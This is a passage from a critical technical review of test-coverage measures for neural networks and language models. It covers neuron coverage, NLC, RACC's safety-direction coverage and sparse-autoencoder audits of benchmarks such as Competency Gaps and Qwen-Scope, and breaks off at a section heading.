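All of these measures are structural, in the terminology of *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), because they count parts of the network. Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, instead measures how unusual an input's activations are compared with those of the training data. One version estimates how likely the activations are, given the training set, and another measures their distance from training activations. To turn surprise into coverage, the tester divides the range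 between a lower and an upper limit into buckets and counts those that contain at least one test input.

NLC, short for Neural Coverage, does without thresholds and buckets. Yuan, Pang and Wang, who proposed it in 2023, measure how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary and how strongly they vary together. For a layer l with m neurons, the score is

NLCₗ = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of neurons i and j over the test set. It is positive when the two outputs tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. The score for the network is the sum over its layers.

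### DeepXplore and its early critics

DeepXplore changes an input in small steps to raise both neuron coverage and disagreement among several models trained for the same task. Disagreement can reveal errors without labels, because when one model steers a car left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. Pei and colleagues ran the search on 15 models and found thousands of errors, at an average of about one per second. In one case, slightly darkening a picture of a road made a driving model turn right, into the guardrail, instead of left.

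The generated inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. The search also directly targeted disagreement, so this result does not show that coverage caused the errors. Pei and colleagues write that high coverage alone may not produce many errors. They included coverage to keep the search from repeatedly finding the same error in different forms.

Critics soon objected that neuron coverage was too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100% of the neurons. Neuron coverage is therefore of little use for assessing a suite of thousands of inputs. The paper also reports corner-case behaviour that appeared only after coverage was complete.

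Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the link on a larger scale in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each one on three sets of adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a model answer wrongly, for a total of 100 models. For each model they computed eight measures of coverage and two of robustness, meaning resistance to such changes. The models' rankings by coverage correlated only weakly with their rankings by robustness, and raising coverage did not improve robustness.

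This is good evidence against using coverage to certify a model. It is less direct evidence about choosing tests, because Dong and colleagues compared models with one another, whereas a tester with a single model wants to know whether a suite with higher coverage finds more of that model's errors.

In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and that coverage can even correlate negatively with fault detection, according to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026).

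### The dispute over NLC

Yuan and colleagues agreed that the existing measures were flawed and blamed their design. They argued that cutting a neuron's output into sections discards the shape of its distribution, and that treating neurons separately ignores how neurons work together. They listed eight requirements for a better measure, such as having no settings to tune, and NLC was the only measure that met all eight.

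They ranked sets of images by how good they judged each set to be, then checked which measures gave the same ranking. They ranked a test set of 10,000 real images above a set of the same size made by adding random noise to 100 of them. They ranked adversarial images that fool the model above the original test set, and the original set above 1,000 images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the model's answers. Only NLC agreed with them on this last comparison.

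In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues question both the formula and the ranking. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, helped design surprise adequacy, a competing measure, but the review's main objection is simple arithmetic. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger suite gets a lower score even though it tests everything the smaller one does.

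Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this problem and proposed updating the score only when a new input raises it. The score then depends on the order of the inputs. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and stays there. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84% to 4.22% on the small images of CIFAR-10 and by 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. A tester comparing two suites whose scores differ by 5% could therefore rank either one higher, depending on the order of the inputs.

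NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. In every case Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, although NLC is supposed to reflect every layer.

Their criticism of the ranking matters more for the wider question. Ranking an adversarial suite higher does not obviously make a coverage measure better, because a suite made up only of adversarial images may reveal many faults while exercising little of the network. Similarly, a single test that triggers a bug usually runs less code than a broad suite that triggers none.

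Kim and colleagues also tested Yuan and colleagues' low ranking of weakly perturbed images. They used 101 mutants, copies of a model with deliberately introduced faults. The original CIFAR-10 test images exposed 44 of them, and perturbed versions that left the model's answers unchanged exposed 46. This difference is too small to show that the perturbed images are better, but it gives no reason to rank them lower.

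The assumption about diversity also found little support. Kim and colleagues took one image from near the centre of each of 100 activation clusters, made noisy copies of these images, and compared the copies' average activity with that of the full test set. The difference was less than a hundredth of the difference for copies of 100 images from a single cluster. By this measure, noisy copies can be nearly as diverse as the full test set if the tester chooses the images to copy well.

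### Coverage in transformer language models

Most of this work concerned image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven coverage measures to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Their main comparisons used BERT, T5 and Llama 2, which range from 110 million to 7 billion parameters. The study covered translation, summarisation and four classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. The researchers averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens of a text before computing coverage, so a neuron that responds strongly to a single word may not count as active.

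#### Errors compared with harmless noise

To test whether coverage tracks errors, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. They made one set of copies with small edits that left the model's answer unchanged and another with similar edits that made the answer wrong. In one example, misspelling "How" left the model's answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" reversed it. If coverage tracks errors, the second set should add much more coverage than the first.

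Errors raised coverage compared with the original texts alone. On Llama 2, boundary coverage rose from 45.0% to between 61.6% and 67.5%, depending on the method used to create the errors. But harmless edits raised coverage almost as much. In decoder-only models, including Llama 2, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with errors and by 21.6 points with harmless edits.

Ren and colleagues put the extra coverage from errors at 0.32%, averaged over all measures and types of model. Elsewhere they give 0.28%, and the values in their results average about 0.23 percentage points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage contains a signal about errors, but it is far too weak to help a tester. The original version of NLC fell when they added the errors, as Kim and colleagues' arithmetic would predict.

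#### Diversity

Coverage did much better at detecting diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with a set of the same size made of slightly edited copies of a small subset, and with a larger set of such copies. They expected coverage to be highest for the originals and lowest for the smaller set of copies. This order held in 26 of 33 configurations (each one model with one version of a measure) on the classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. On Llama 2, for example, boundary coverage was 45.0% for the originals, 36.2% for the larger set of copies and 26.3% for the smaller one.

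Most of the failures came from two kinds of metric. Basic neuron coverage with a low threshold was already close to 100% for every set, so it could not distinguish between them. The two versions of NLC matched the expected order in only 3 of 6 classification configurations.

The expected order comes from Yuan and colleagues' evaluation, so Kim and colleagues' objection also applies here. Near-copies may be more varied in a network's internal representations than they seem to a person. The contrast is also extreme, since few testers would mistake thousands of edited copies for a varied suite. Ren and colleagues add some evidence on smaller differences. In one configuration for each kind of task, coverage generally rose as they drew the copies from more source texts while keeping the set's size fixed.

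They then tested the effect of category diversity by comparing 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. On Llama 2, strong activation coverage was 29.1% for the 2,500 texts, 32.7% for the 5,000 from one class, and 45.1% for the 5,000 from two classes.

This result is less useful to a tester than it sounds. Ren and colleagues had trained each model to tell these classes apart, so its activations were bound to differ between them. A tester who already has the class labels can also balance a suite by counting the examples in each class, which takes little effort.

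#### Using coverage to guide the search for errors

A tester can also use coverage to decide which inputs to modify further. Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 variants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided search, a variant that increased coverage went back into the pool for further changes. The number of variants that made a classifier change its answer was:

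| Guidance | Errors in 10,000 variants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | 15.89% |
| Basic neuron coverage | 1,604 | 16.04% |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 18.01% |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 18.15% |
| All three combined | 2,045 | 20.45% |

The combined search gained 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors. The study's introduction gives a gain of 3.35%, which matches none of these results. Basic neuron coverage gained 0.15 points, well within what chance would produce. Computing all three measures took about 265 seconds on the classification tasks and more than two hours on translation and summarisation.

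Coverage may not explain all of the larger gains. The random method changed only the original texts, while the guided search also changed its own earlier variants. The guided search therefore edited some texts several times, which could make a model change its answer more often regardless of how it chose them. Repeated edits can also change what a text means, in which case the new answer may be correct. A fairer baseline would return randomly chosen variants to the pool for further editing at the same rate.

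### Measuring coverage along safety directions

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that counting all neurons is the wrong approach for safety tests, because most of a large model's activity has nothing to do with whether a request is harmful. Several older measures also need each neuron's range over the full training set, which is impractical to compute for a large language model.

RACC measures coverage along a small number of directions in the model's representation space. The tester first assembles a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts and records the model's activations for each at a middle layer. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions along which these activations vary most. For a new prompt x, the activation of direction j is

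fⱼ(x) = vⱼᵀ(h(x) − μ₀)

where h(x) is the prompt's activation vector, μ₀ is the average vector of the calibration set, and vⱼ is the direction. The formula gives the prompt's position along that direction, relative to the average calibration prompt. Wei and colleagues repeat the procedure at four neighbouring layers and average the coverage scores.

They want a coverage measure for safety testing to meet three principles. Rewording a prompt already in the suite should add little coverage, and so should harmless prompts. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to produce harmful content, should add a lot.

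RACC has six measures in two groups. One group treats directions separately:

- the share of directions that at least one prompt activates above a threshold
- the share that rank among a prompt's two strongest directions at least once
- the share of intensity levels reached along each direction.

The other group of measures concerns combinations of directions. The first uses k-means to divide the calibration prompts into 32 clusters by their positions along the directions, then calculates the share of clusters that the test suite reaches. This measure is the closest to sampling from internal clusters. The second counts pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together, and the third counts clusters that have a test prompt far from their centre.

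#### Comparisons with neuron-level measures

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three open models with about 7 billion parameters, using two benchmarks of harmful prompts: SorryBench, with 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic, with 10. They added equal numbers of different kinds of prompt to a starting suite and recorded the average percentage change in RACC's six measures and in five neuron-level ones:

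| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Reworded copies | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

The clearest difference is for harmless prompts, which greatly raise neuron-level coverage but barely affect RACC. The neuron-level measures are working correctly here, because they respond to any new kind of input, and harmless requests are new to a suite of harmful ones.

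RACC's advantage on jailbreaks is less certain. On SorryBench, jailbreaks raised the neuron-level measures more than they raised RACC. Wei and colleagues also varied RACC's settings on one model, Vicuna. At the default settings, jailbreaks added less coverage than ordinary harmful prompts on five of the six measures on both benchmarks, which contradicts the paper's statement that jailbreaks consistently added more.

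RACC did help to sort a mixed pool of prompts. Half of the pool consisted of reworded or harmless prompts, and the task was to pick out the rest. When Wei and colleagues selected half of the batches by RACC's single-direction measures, the valid ratio averaged 74.7% on SorryBench, compared with 25.3% for neuron-level coverage. Random selection would give about 50%, so the neuron-level measures did worse than chance, presumably because they favoured the harmless prompts. In a separate test on a pool of successful and failed jailbreaks, the half of the batches chosen by RACC contained 110 to 115 successful ones, while the half chosen by neuron-level coverage contained 89.

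#### The return of human categories

RACC uses the model's own activations, but people choose the prompts that define its directions. Wei and colleagues drew these calibration prompts from the same benchmarks they used for testing and balanced them by the benchmarks' category labels, so human categories in effect determine which parts of the model's representation count toward coverage.

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on only two categories of harm from ORBench and scored three suites of equal size. A suite drawn from one of those categories and one other scored 10% lower than a suite drawn from both, and a suite drawn from two other categories scored 25% lower. They present this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. It also means that if a tester forgets to include a kind of harm in the calibration set, prompts that test it add little to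 the RACC score, and the score may not reveal that such prompts are missing from a suite.

The same choice complicates another result. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of ORBench categories in a 100-prompt suite from two to ten, RACC rose by 52% and neuron-level coverage by only 1%. RACC had an advantage because its calibration set was balanced across those ten categories. Neuron-level measures did track categories in Ren and colleagues' study, but the classifiers there had a similar advantage because they had been trained on the classes in the test. Coverage seems to follow human categories best when the model has been trained on those categories or the measure has been calibrated on them.

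The strongest direction on ORBench responded to prompts about deception from two different categories, so the directions don't simply copy the labels. But every calibration prompt is harmful and the formula subtracts their average, so the directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another and may not capture what separates them from harmless ones. A harmless-sounding question about protecting data increased the measure for pairs of directions more than any other prompt.

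### Coverage, diversity and faults

Coverage and diversity tend to rise together because different kinds of input activate different neurons. Coverage does not measure whether the model handles those inputs correctly. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, an edit that caused an error covered almost the same parts of the network as one that did not, so coverage could not distinguish the two.

One input is also enough to cover a cluster or a section of a neuron's range, but it is often not enough to reveal a fault there. Suppose a model fails on 5% of the inputs in some cluster. A suite with one input from that cluster covers it but has a 95% chance of missing the failure. A tester would need 59 inputs from the cluster to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and only the first would increase a coverage measure that counts clusters.

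Low coverage is therefore more informative than high coverage. If ordinary use of a model activates many neurons that a test suite never activates, testers have a reason to look for missing kinds of input, but complete coverage is not a comparable reason to stop testing. This also applies when testers measure coverage of sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons, or use gaps in coverage to decide what new text to write.

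Diversity could still help find faults when a model fails on a whole kind of input that the suite lacks. Ren and colleagues' comparison of errors with noise does not test this, because they made their errors by editing texts already in the suite, so every error resembled an input that the suite covered. Researchers could test it directly by planting failures in particular kinds of input, as slice-discovery researchers do. They could then select suites of equal size by coverage, by another model's embeddings and at random, and count how many planted failures each suite exposes.

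## Audits of existing benchmarks with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoder features usually have text labels, so a feature that a suite never activates suggests a missing subject, whereas an inactive neuron doesn't show a tester what kind of input to add. Bohacek and colleagues use the labels to audit benchmarks one feature at a time, looking for subjects that benchmarks leave out or that models handle badly. The evaluation chapter of *Qwen-Scope* compares benchmarks by the full sets of features they activate, without using the labels.

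Bohacek and colleagues applied their method, Competency Gaps, to two models and ten benchmarks in a December 2025 preprint. The June 2026 version, for the ICML 2026 conference, covers five models and more than a dozen benchmarks. The figures below are from the June version, though its main results, for Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks, also appear in the preprint.

### How Competency Gaps scores a feature

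Let s(c, i) be the average activation of feature c over the tokens of item i. The feature's coverage in a benchmark is its total over all items, divided by the total for an average feature in the dictionary:

coverage(c) = Σᵢ s(c, i) / [(1/K) Σ_c′ Σᵢ s(c′, i)]

K is the number of features in the dictionary. A coverage of 1 means the benchmark activates the feature as much as it activates the average feature.

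The model's score on a feature is an average of its marks, with more weight on the items where the feature is more active:

score(c) = Σᵢ mᵢ s(c, i) / Σᵢ s(c, i)

where mᵢ is the benchmark's mark for item i, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a dictionary has four features and a benchmark has three prompts. On the first prompt, the addition feature has a value of 2 on one of five tokens and 0 on the others, so its average is 0.4. The table gives invented values for the rest:

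| | Addition | Cooking times | Dates | Refusal | Model's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two prices | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the cooking times of two dishes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count the days between two dates | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| **Coverage** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| **Score** | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | undefined | |

The four totals average 0.6, so the coverage of addition is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2. Its score is (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) / 1.2 = 0.5. This is lower than the two-thirds of prompts the model answered correctly, because the addition feature was most active on the prompt the model got wrong.

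For a suite of benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues average a feature's coverage over all the benchmarks and its score over only the benchmarks that activate it. They call a feature "missing" if its average coverage is below a small threshold, and a "model gap" if its average score is below the same threshold. They write the threshold as e⁻⁵, which is literally about 0.007 but may mean 0.00001. They count the 10% of non-missing features with the lowest coverage as underrepresented, so even a balanced suite has underrepresented features.

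In the example, refusal is missing, and a single wrong answer makes cooking times a model gap. The score is divided by the feature's total activation, so a score based on one item looks as reliable as one based on thousands. For three of the five models, the researchers list only features that activate in at least five benchmarks and 50 items, but they mention no such filter for the main Llama results.

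### Features missing from the benchmarks

The ten main benchmarks cover factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. In Llama's dictionary, 314 features (about 1%) were missing from all ten. These features include "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Every benchmark except Vectara, which tests factual accuracy, lacked at least 30% of the features.

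Two results from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, are easy to check against the benchmarks. Compilation and computer security were among the least covered features in SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software, and none of the 12 software projects behind SWE-Bench is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, the researchers looked for pairs of features with low coverage and found "Cuba" with "invasions or military conflict". A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis. But the dictionary has at least 159,000 features, which form more than 12 billion pairs. Any benchmark lacks most of these pairs, so a person still has to notice which missing ones matter.

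The suite may cover the subjects of other missing features. With the dictionary for a DeepSeek model, a feature labeled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry" is missing from the whole suite, although MATH, one of the suite's benchmarks, has trigonometry problems. Either the label is wrong or other features represent trigonometry in those problems.

The audit's results also depend on which text the method analyses. For the main suite, it analyses the benchmark's inputs but not the model's answers. A feature for the assistant explaining its limitations may activate mostly while the assistant is answering, so it could appear to be missing even from a benchmark that tests this behaviour.

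Some features may also have high or low coverage on almost any text. Bohacek and colleagues separately analysed prompts and answers from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. "Step-by-step mathematical explanations and calculations" was among the best-covered features in both Chatbot Arena and the ten benchmarks, and "Discussions of factual accuracy and consistency checking" was among the worst-covered in both. The researchers conclude that benchmarks are skewed towards a small number of features, but a sparse dictionary could produce a skew on ordinary text too. Measuring coverage on a large sample of ordinary text would show how much of the skew comes from the benchmarks.

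### Which missing features are relevant

A mathematics benchmark doesn't need to cover cooking, so someone has to decide which missing features are relevant to it. Bohacek and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to do this. They gave it a description of the benchmark and a list of feature labels, and asked whether any were "absolutely critical" for evaluating that benchmark. For AGI Eval, a collection of exam questions, Gemini's selections included "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence".

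That choice seems reasonable, but others are debatable. One feature selected for LogicBench, which tests logical reasoning in English, was "Mathematical and logical concepts across multiple languages", but few people would fault an English test for omitting it.

The later version adds a broader check, in which Gemini judged whether each feature was relevant to each benchmark, meaning that activating it would plausibly help or hurt accuracy. Gemini judged 53.1% of the features in Gemma 2 2B's dictionary relevant to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, but only 30.7% of those in Llama's. The order of the benchmarks by share of relevant features was nearly the same with both dictionaries, from broad tests of knowledge down to WinoGrande, which tests the ability to identify what a pronoun refers to. Gemini's judgements are therefore useful for comparing benchmarks, but the share of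 relevant features depends heavily on the dictionary and its labels.

The researchers looked at examples in a web tool, but they do not report how often people agreed with Gemini. The claim that benchmarks miss features central to their purpose therefore depends on how Gemini interpreted short labels, which a language model also wrote. The list of missing features can still suggest new test items if someone first checks which texts activate each feature.

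### What a low score means

Llama's lowest-scoring features include "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" and features about cooking times, historical dates, palindromes and the addition sign. Its highest-scoring features concern programming and eagerness to help. Bohacek and colleagues think these results confirm known weaknesses, including sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with the user.

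The score for refusals is based on Llama's marks on ten benchmarks, none of which tests whether a model refuses inappropriate requests, so the low score does not show that Llama is bad at refusing. If the refusal feature is active on a mathematics problem that Llama gets wrong, for example, the feature's score falls. Features about refusals and boundaries also had some of the lowest coverage, so their scores may rest on little evidence.

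Other labels are even harder to interpret as weaknesses. Qwen3-4B's lowest-scoring features include "prepositions" on SWE-Bench and "Punctuation" on MMLU. One of Llama's lowest-scoring features was about adjusting image contrast, although Llama reads only text. The researchers found that it activated on image metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials.

A wrong answer can have many causes, but in Competency Gaps it lowers the score of every feature active on the question, whatever the cause. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, argue that ordinary benchmark scores already mask the mix of skills a task demands. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for auditing individual prompts, gives an example from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. One question, about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias, but a model can also fail it by losing track of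 who is who.

Item difficulty can also make a feature look like a weakness when it isn't one. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy items, which a model gets right 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it gets right 30% of the time. A feature for fractions is equally active on 10 of the easy items and 40 of the hard ones, and has no effect on accuracy. Its expected score is (10 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.3) / 50 = 0.42, which is lower than the model's overall accuracy of 0.60 only because the feature occurs mostly in hard items.

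The same thing happens across benchmarks. Mistral 7B answered 7.7% of MATH problems correctly in one of the comparisons, so a feature that occurs only in MATH would tend to score about 0.08, whatever it represents. A feature found only in easier benchmarks would score much higher.

Bohacek and colleagues call this the "hard-question confound" and leave correcting it to future work. The later version adds this warning. A tester could reduce the problem by comparing items of similar difficulty, as judged by other models' results. In the fractions example, accuracy would be 90% on easy items and 30% on hard items, with or without the feature, so the apparent weakness would disappear.

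A tester can also change the suspected cause while keeping the rest of the item fixed, as the later version does in one experiment. Qwen3-4B had a low score on a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names", so the researchers wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly in eight of the ten runs without names and three of the ten with them.

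The researchers call this direct evidence of a weakness with foreign names, but the result comes from one problem, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The experiment also lacks a comparison with familiar names such as Tom and Mark, which matters most because adding any names changes the problem. Repeating it with many problems and both kinds of name would show whether the feature had identified a real weakness.

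### Checks on the scores

Bohacek and colleagues reran the analysis for Llama 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items in every benchmark. The standard deviation was 0.014 for scores and 0.025 for coverage. For Gemma, the corresponding values were 0.012 and 0.011.

This shows that the overall results do not depend on a few items. But the results are similar partly because any two of these runs share most of their items. For a simple average, dropping 20% of the items produces only about half the variation that collecting a new benchmark of the same size would. A single figure for the whole dictionary can also miss large changes in rare features. Stability also doesn't show that a score reflects weakness, since a score that reflects difficulty instead would be just as stable.

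In the removal test, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring features and removed the 100 items most strongly associated with them. The median feature score fell by 0.6% for Llama. When they did the same for the 100 lowest-scoring features, the median rose by 1.3%. For Gemma, the changes were 0.8% and 0.5%.

The formula makes this result almost inevitable. A feature has a high score because the model did well on the items that activate it, so removing those items mostly removes correct answers. In the three-prompt example, removing the cooking prompt raises the score for addition from 0.5 to 1, even if the feature's label is meaningless. A better control would remove equal numbers of right and wrong answers chosen without regard to features, then check whether the feature-based removal had any additional effect.

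In a more informative check, the researchers repeated the Llama analysis with Gemma 2 2B's activations and dictionary. The distributions of scores and coverage had similar shapes and medians for both models, and some themes recurred. For example, Llama's low-scoring features included "Explaining time requirements and duration", and Gemma's included "Dates and numeric sequences".

The agreement is loose, as the researchers stress. Two long lists of features will contain some related labels by chance, and the paper reports no measure of how often the themes match. Even retraining a dictionary for the same model can change its features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of the features recur when training starts from a different random seed.

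If the results carry over between models, that weakens the case for using the tested model's own features. Bohacek and colleagues chose internal features over text embeddings partly because embeddings have no connection to the model under test, but Gemma's features have no direct connection to Llama either. The researchers did not run the same scoring on clusters of text embeddings, which would have shown whether internal features add anything.

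### Comparisons with other ways of finding weaknesses

The later version also compares Competency Gaps with three existing methods. One of them, AutoDetect, uses language models to write questions and grade the answers in 116 categories of mathematics, coding and instruction following. Bohacek and colleagues had Gemini match each category to features, then checked whether the two methods found the same weaknesses.

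For Gemma, Competency Gaps flagged all 116 categories as weak, including the 43 in which AutoDetect had found a weakness. For Llama, it flagged all but one, and AutoDetect had flagged that one. The paper counts the other 73 Gemma categories as gaps that AutoDetect missed. But a method that flags everything will always recover what another method finds, so the high rate of agreement is not evidence that the gaps are real.

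The comparison with garak, a tool that probes models for safety and security failures, has the same problem. The researchers used 11 of garak's categories. Competency Gaps flagged all 11 for Gemma, where garak had flagged nine, and nine for Llama, including the three that garak had flagged.

The method found more than 10,000 gaps outside garak's categories, in a Gemma dictionary of about 16,000 features. A category matched to five features at random would have about a 99% chance of including at least one gap. This count is hard to reconcile with the definition of a gap as a score near zero, so these comparisons may have used a looser threshold.

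EvalTree, the remaining method, describes the skill behind each question and groups the questions using text embeddings of those descriptions. It reports a group as a weakness only if a statistical test shows that the model's accuracy on it is low. On MATH, it found between 4 and 71 weaknesses per model. One weakness it found for the DeepSeek model was using polynomial techniques to study roots, while the lowest-scoring features included "multi-digit numbers" and "boxed numerical answers in a mathematical context".

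Bohacek and colleagues call the two methods complementary because EvalTree identifies broad skills and the features add fine detail. A tester would find EvalTree's description easier to turn into new questions. The researchers did not test either description on newly written questions.

### Footprint and redundancy in Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* avoids the problem of interpreting labels because it uses only which features are active. For each item x, the Qwen Team records F(x), the set of features active at the last token. The footprint of a benchmark D is the set of features that at least one of its N items activates:

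F(D) = F(x₁) ∪ F(x₂) ∪ … ∪ F(x_N)

The team wanted to know whether footprints can predict how many of a benchmark's items a developer could drop without changing how it ranks models. To measure this directly, they take a panel of models, draw random subsets of n items and compare each subset's ranking with the full ranking. They use Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If τₙ is the average over many subsets of size n, performance-based redundancy is

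R(D) = (1/N) Σₙ τₙ

A high value means that small subsets already give nearly the full ranking. Measuring it requires every model's answers to the whole benchmark, so the team proposes a substitute based on features. Let cₙ be the average share of the footprint that n random items activate. Feature redundancy is

R̂(D) = (Σₙ cₙ) / |F(D)|

where |F(D)| is the number of features in the footprint.

Suppose three items activate the features {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b}. The footprint has three features. One item covers two-thirds of it, two items cover eight-ninths on average and all three cover everything, so feature redundancy is (2/3 + 8/9 + 1) / 3 = 0.85. If the items instead activate {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f}, the footprint has six features and the redundancy is (1/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 6 = 0.33.

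The Qwen Team computed both measures for 17 benchmarks, using a panel of 26 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). The rank correlation between the measures was about 0.85, so small subsets tended to preserve the ranking better on benchmarks with higher feature redundancy.

With 17 benchmarks, this result is compatible with a true correlation from roughly 0.6 to 0.95. The uncertainty is probably larger because the benchmarks are not independent (four are versions of MMLU).

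### Whether size explains the correlation

Both measures of redundancy tend to rise with the number of items. For example, if a dictionary had 10,000 features, each active on a random 1% of items, a benchmark of 100 items would have a feature redundancy of about 0.009, and a benchmark of 1,000 items of the same kind would have about 0.090.

Performance-based redundancy rises with benchmark size for a similar reason. If 200 questions are enough to rank the models almost correctly, those questions make up half of a benchmark of 400 but only 1% of a benchmark of 20,000. The average of τₙ over all subset sizes will be much closer to 1 for the larger benchmark.

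A large benchmark is plausibly redundant because it has more questions that could be removed. The number of questions alone might therefore predict performance-based redundancy about as well as the sparse autoencoder's features do, but the Qwen Team does not report that comparison.

*Qwen-Scope* gives two examples showing that benchmark size does not fully explain the redundancy ranking. GSM8K has 1,319 questions and MMLU-Redux has 3,000, yet GSM8K is more redundant on both measures. SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions but relatively low redundancy. To show how much the features add, the paper would need to report the correlation between the two measures after controlling for the number of questions.

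### Whether one developer's checkpoints are enough

The 26 checkpoints differed in training length and data mix. How redundant a benchmark looks depends on how far apart the models in the panel are in ability. An early checkpoint may be so much weaker than a late one that a few questions are enough to rank them correctly, but Yauney and colleagues found that models of similar ability take far more questions to tell apart. Questions that are redundant for tracking a training run could therefore all be needed to compare close competitors.

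Checkpoints from one developer also probably share much of their design and data, so they may get the same questions wrong. A question they all answer correctly doesn't affect their ranking, but it might still help rank other developers' models. Maia Polo and colleagues' anchor points had a similar problem with specialized models.

The Qwen Team recommends using feature redundancy to rank models quickly during development, and related checkpoints are a sensible set of models to test for that purpose. Extending the result to public comparisons would require testing finished models from several developers.

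### Overlap between benchmarks

To compare two benchmarks, *Qwen-Scope* measures how much of one footprint lies inside the other:

overlap(A, B) = |F(A) ∩ F(B)| / |F(A)|

MATH activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, but GSM8K activates only 10% of those that MATH activates. Both percentages describe the same set of shared features, so MATH must activate about six times as many features as GSM8K.

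A benchmark with a large footprint will cover more of any other benchmark's features, even if the two aren't closely related. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which test knowledge across many subjects, cover 56% to 68% of the features of TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems. MATH covers about as much of GSM8K (63%). To interpret that figure, a tester would want to know how much of GSM8K's footprint is covered by an unrelated benchmark with a footprint as large as MATH's.

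The Qwen Team also tested whether benchmarks with overlapping features rank models similarly. For each pair of benchmarks, they measured feature overlap by dividing the number of shared features by the size of the smaller footprint, and score similarity by correlating the models' scores on the two benchmarks. Across 28 pairs, the correlation between feature overlap and score similarity was 68.4%.

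Models that train for longer tend to improve on everything, which makes even unrelated benchmarks look similar. To remove this effect, the team used MMLU as a measure of general ability, M, and calculated a partial correlation for each pair:

r(A, B | M) = (r_AB − r_AM · r_BM) / √((1 − r_AM²)(1 − r_BM²))

For example, if two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with each other and with MMLU, their partial correlation after controlling for MMLU is only 0.47. After this adjustment, the correlation between feature overlap and score similarity rose to 75.5%. A rank-based version of this correlation rose from 60.7% to 71.3%.

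These results suggest that footprints reflect something about what benchmarks test. But the 28 pairs come from eight benchmarks, each appearing in seven pairs, so they provide much less evidence than 28 independent comparisons would. One or two benchmarks could easily account for a rise of seven percentage points.

Three of the eight are programming benchmarks, and their footprints form a cluster. If scores on these three also rise and fall together, and do so differently from scores on the other five, that alone could produce much of the correlation. A tester could get the same information by labelling each benchmark as programming or not. The Qwen Team does not compare footprints with such labels or with text embeddings, so it is unclear how much the features add to what people already know about the benchmarks.

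### Whether shared features justify dropping GSM8K

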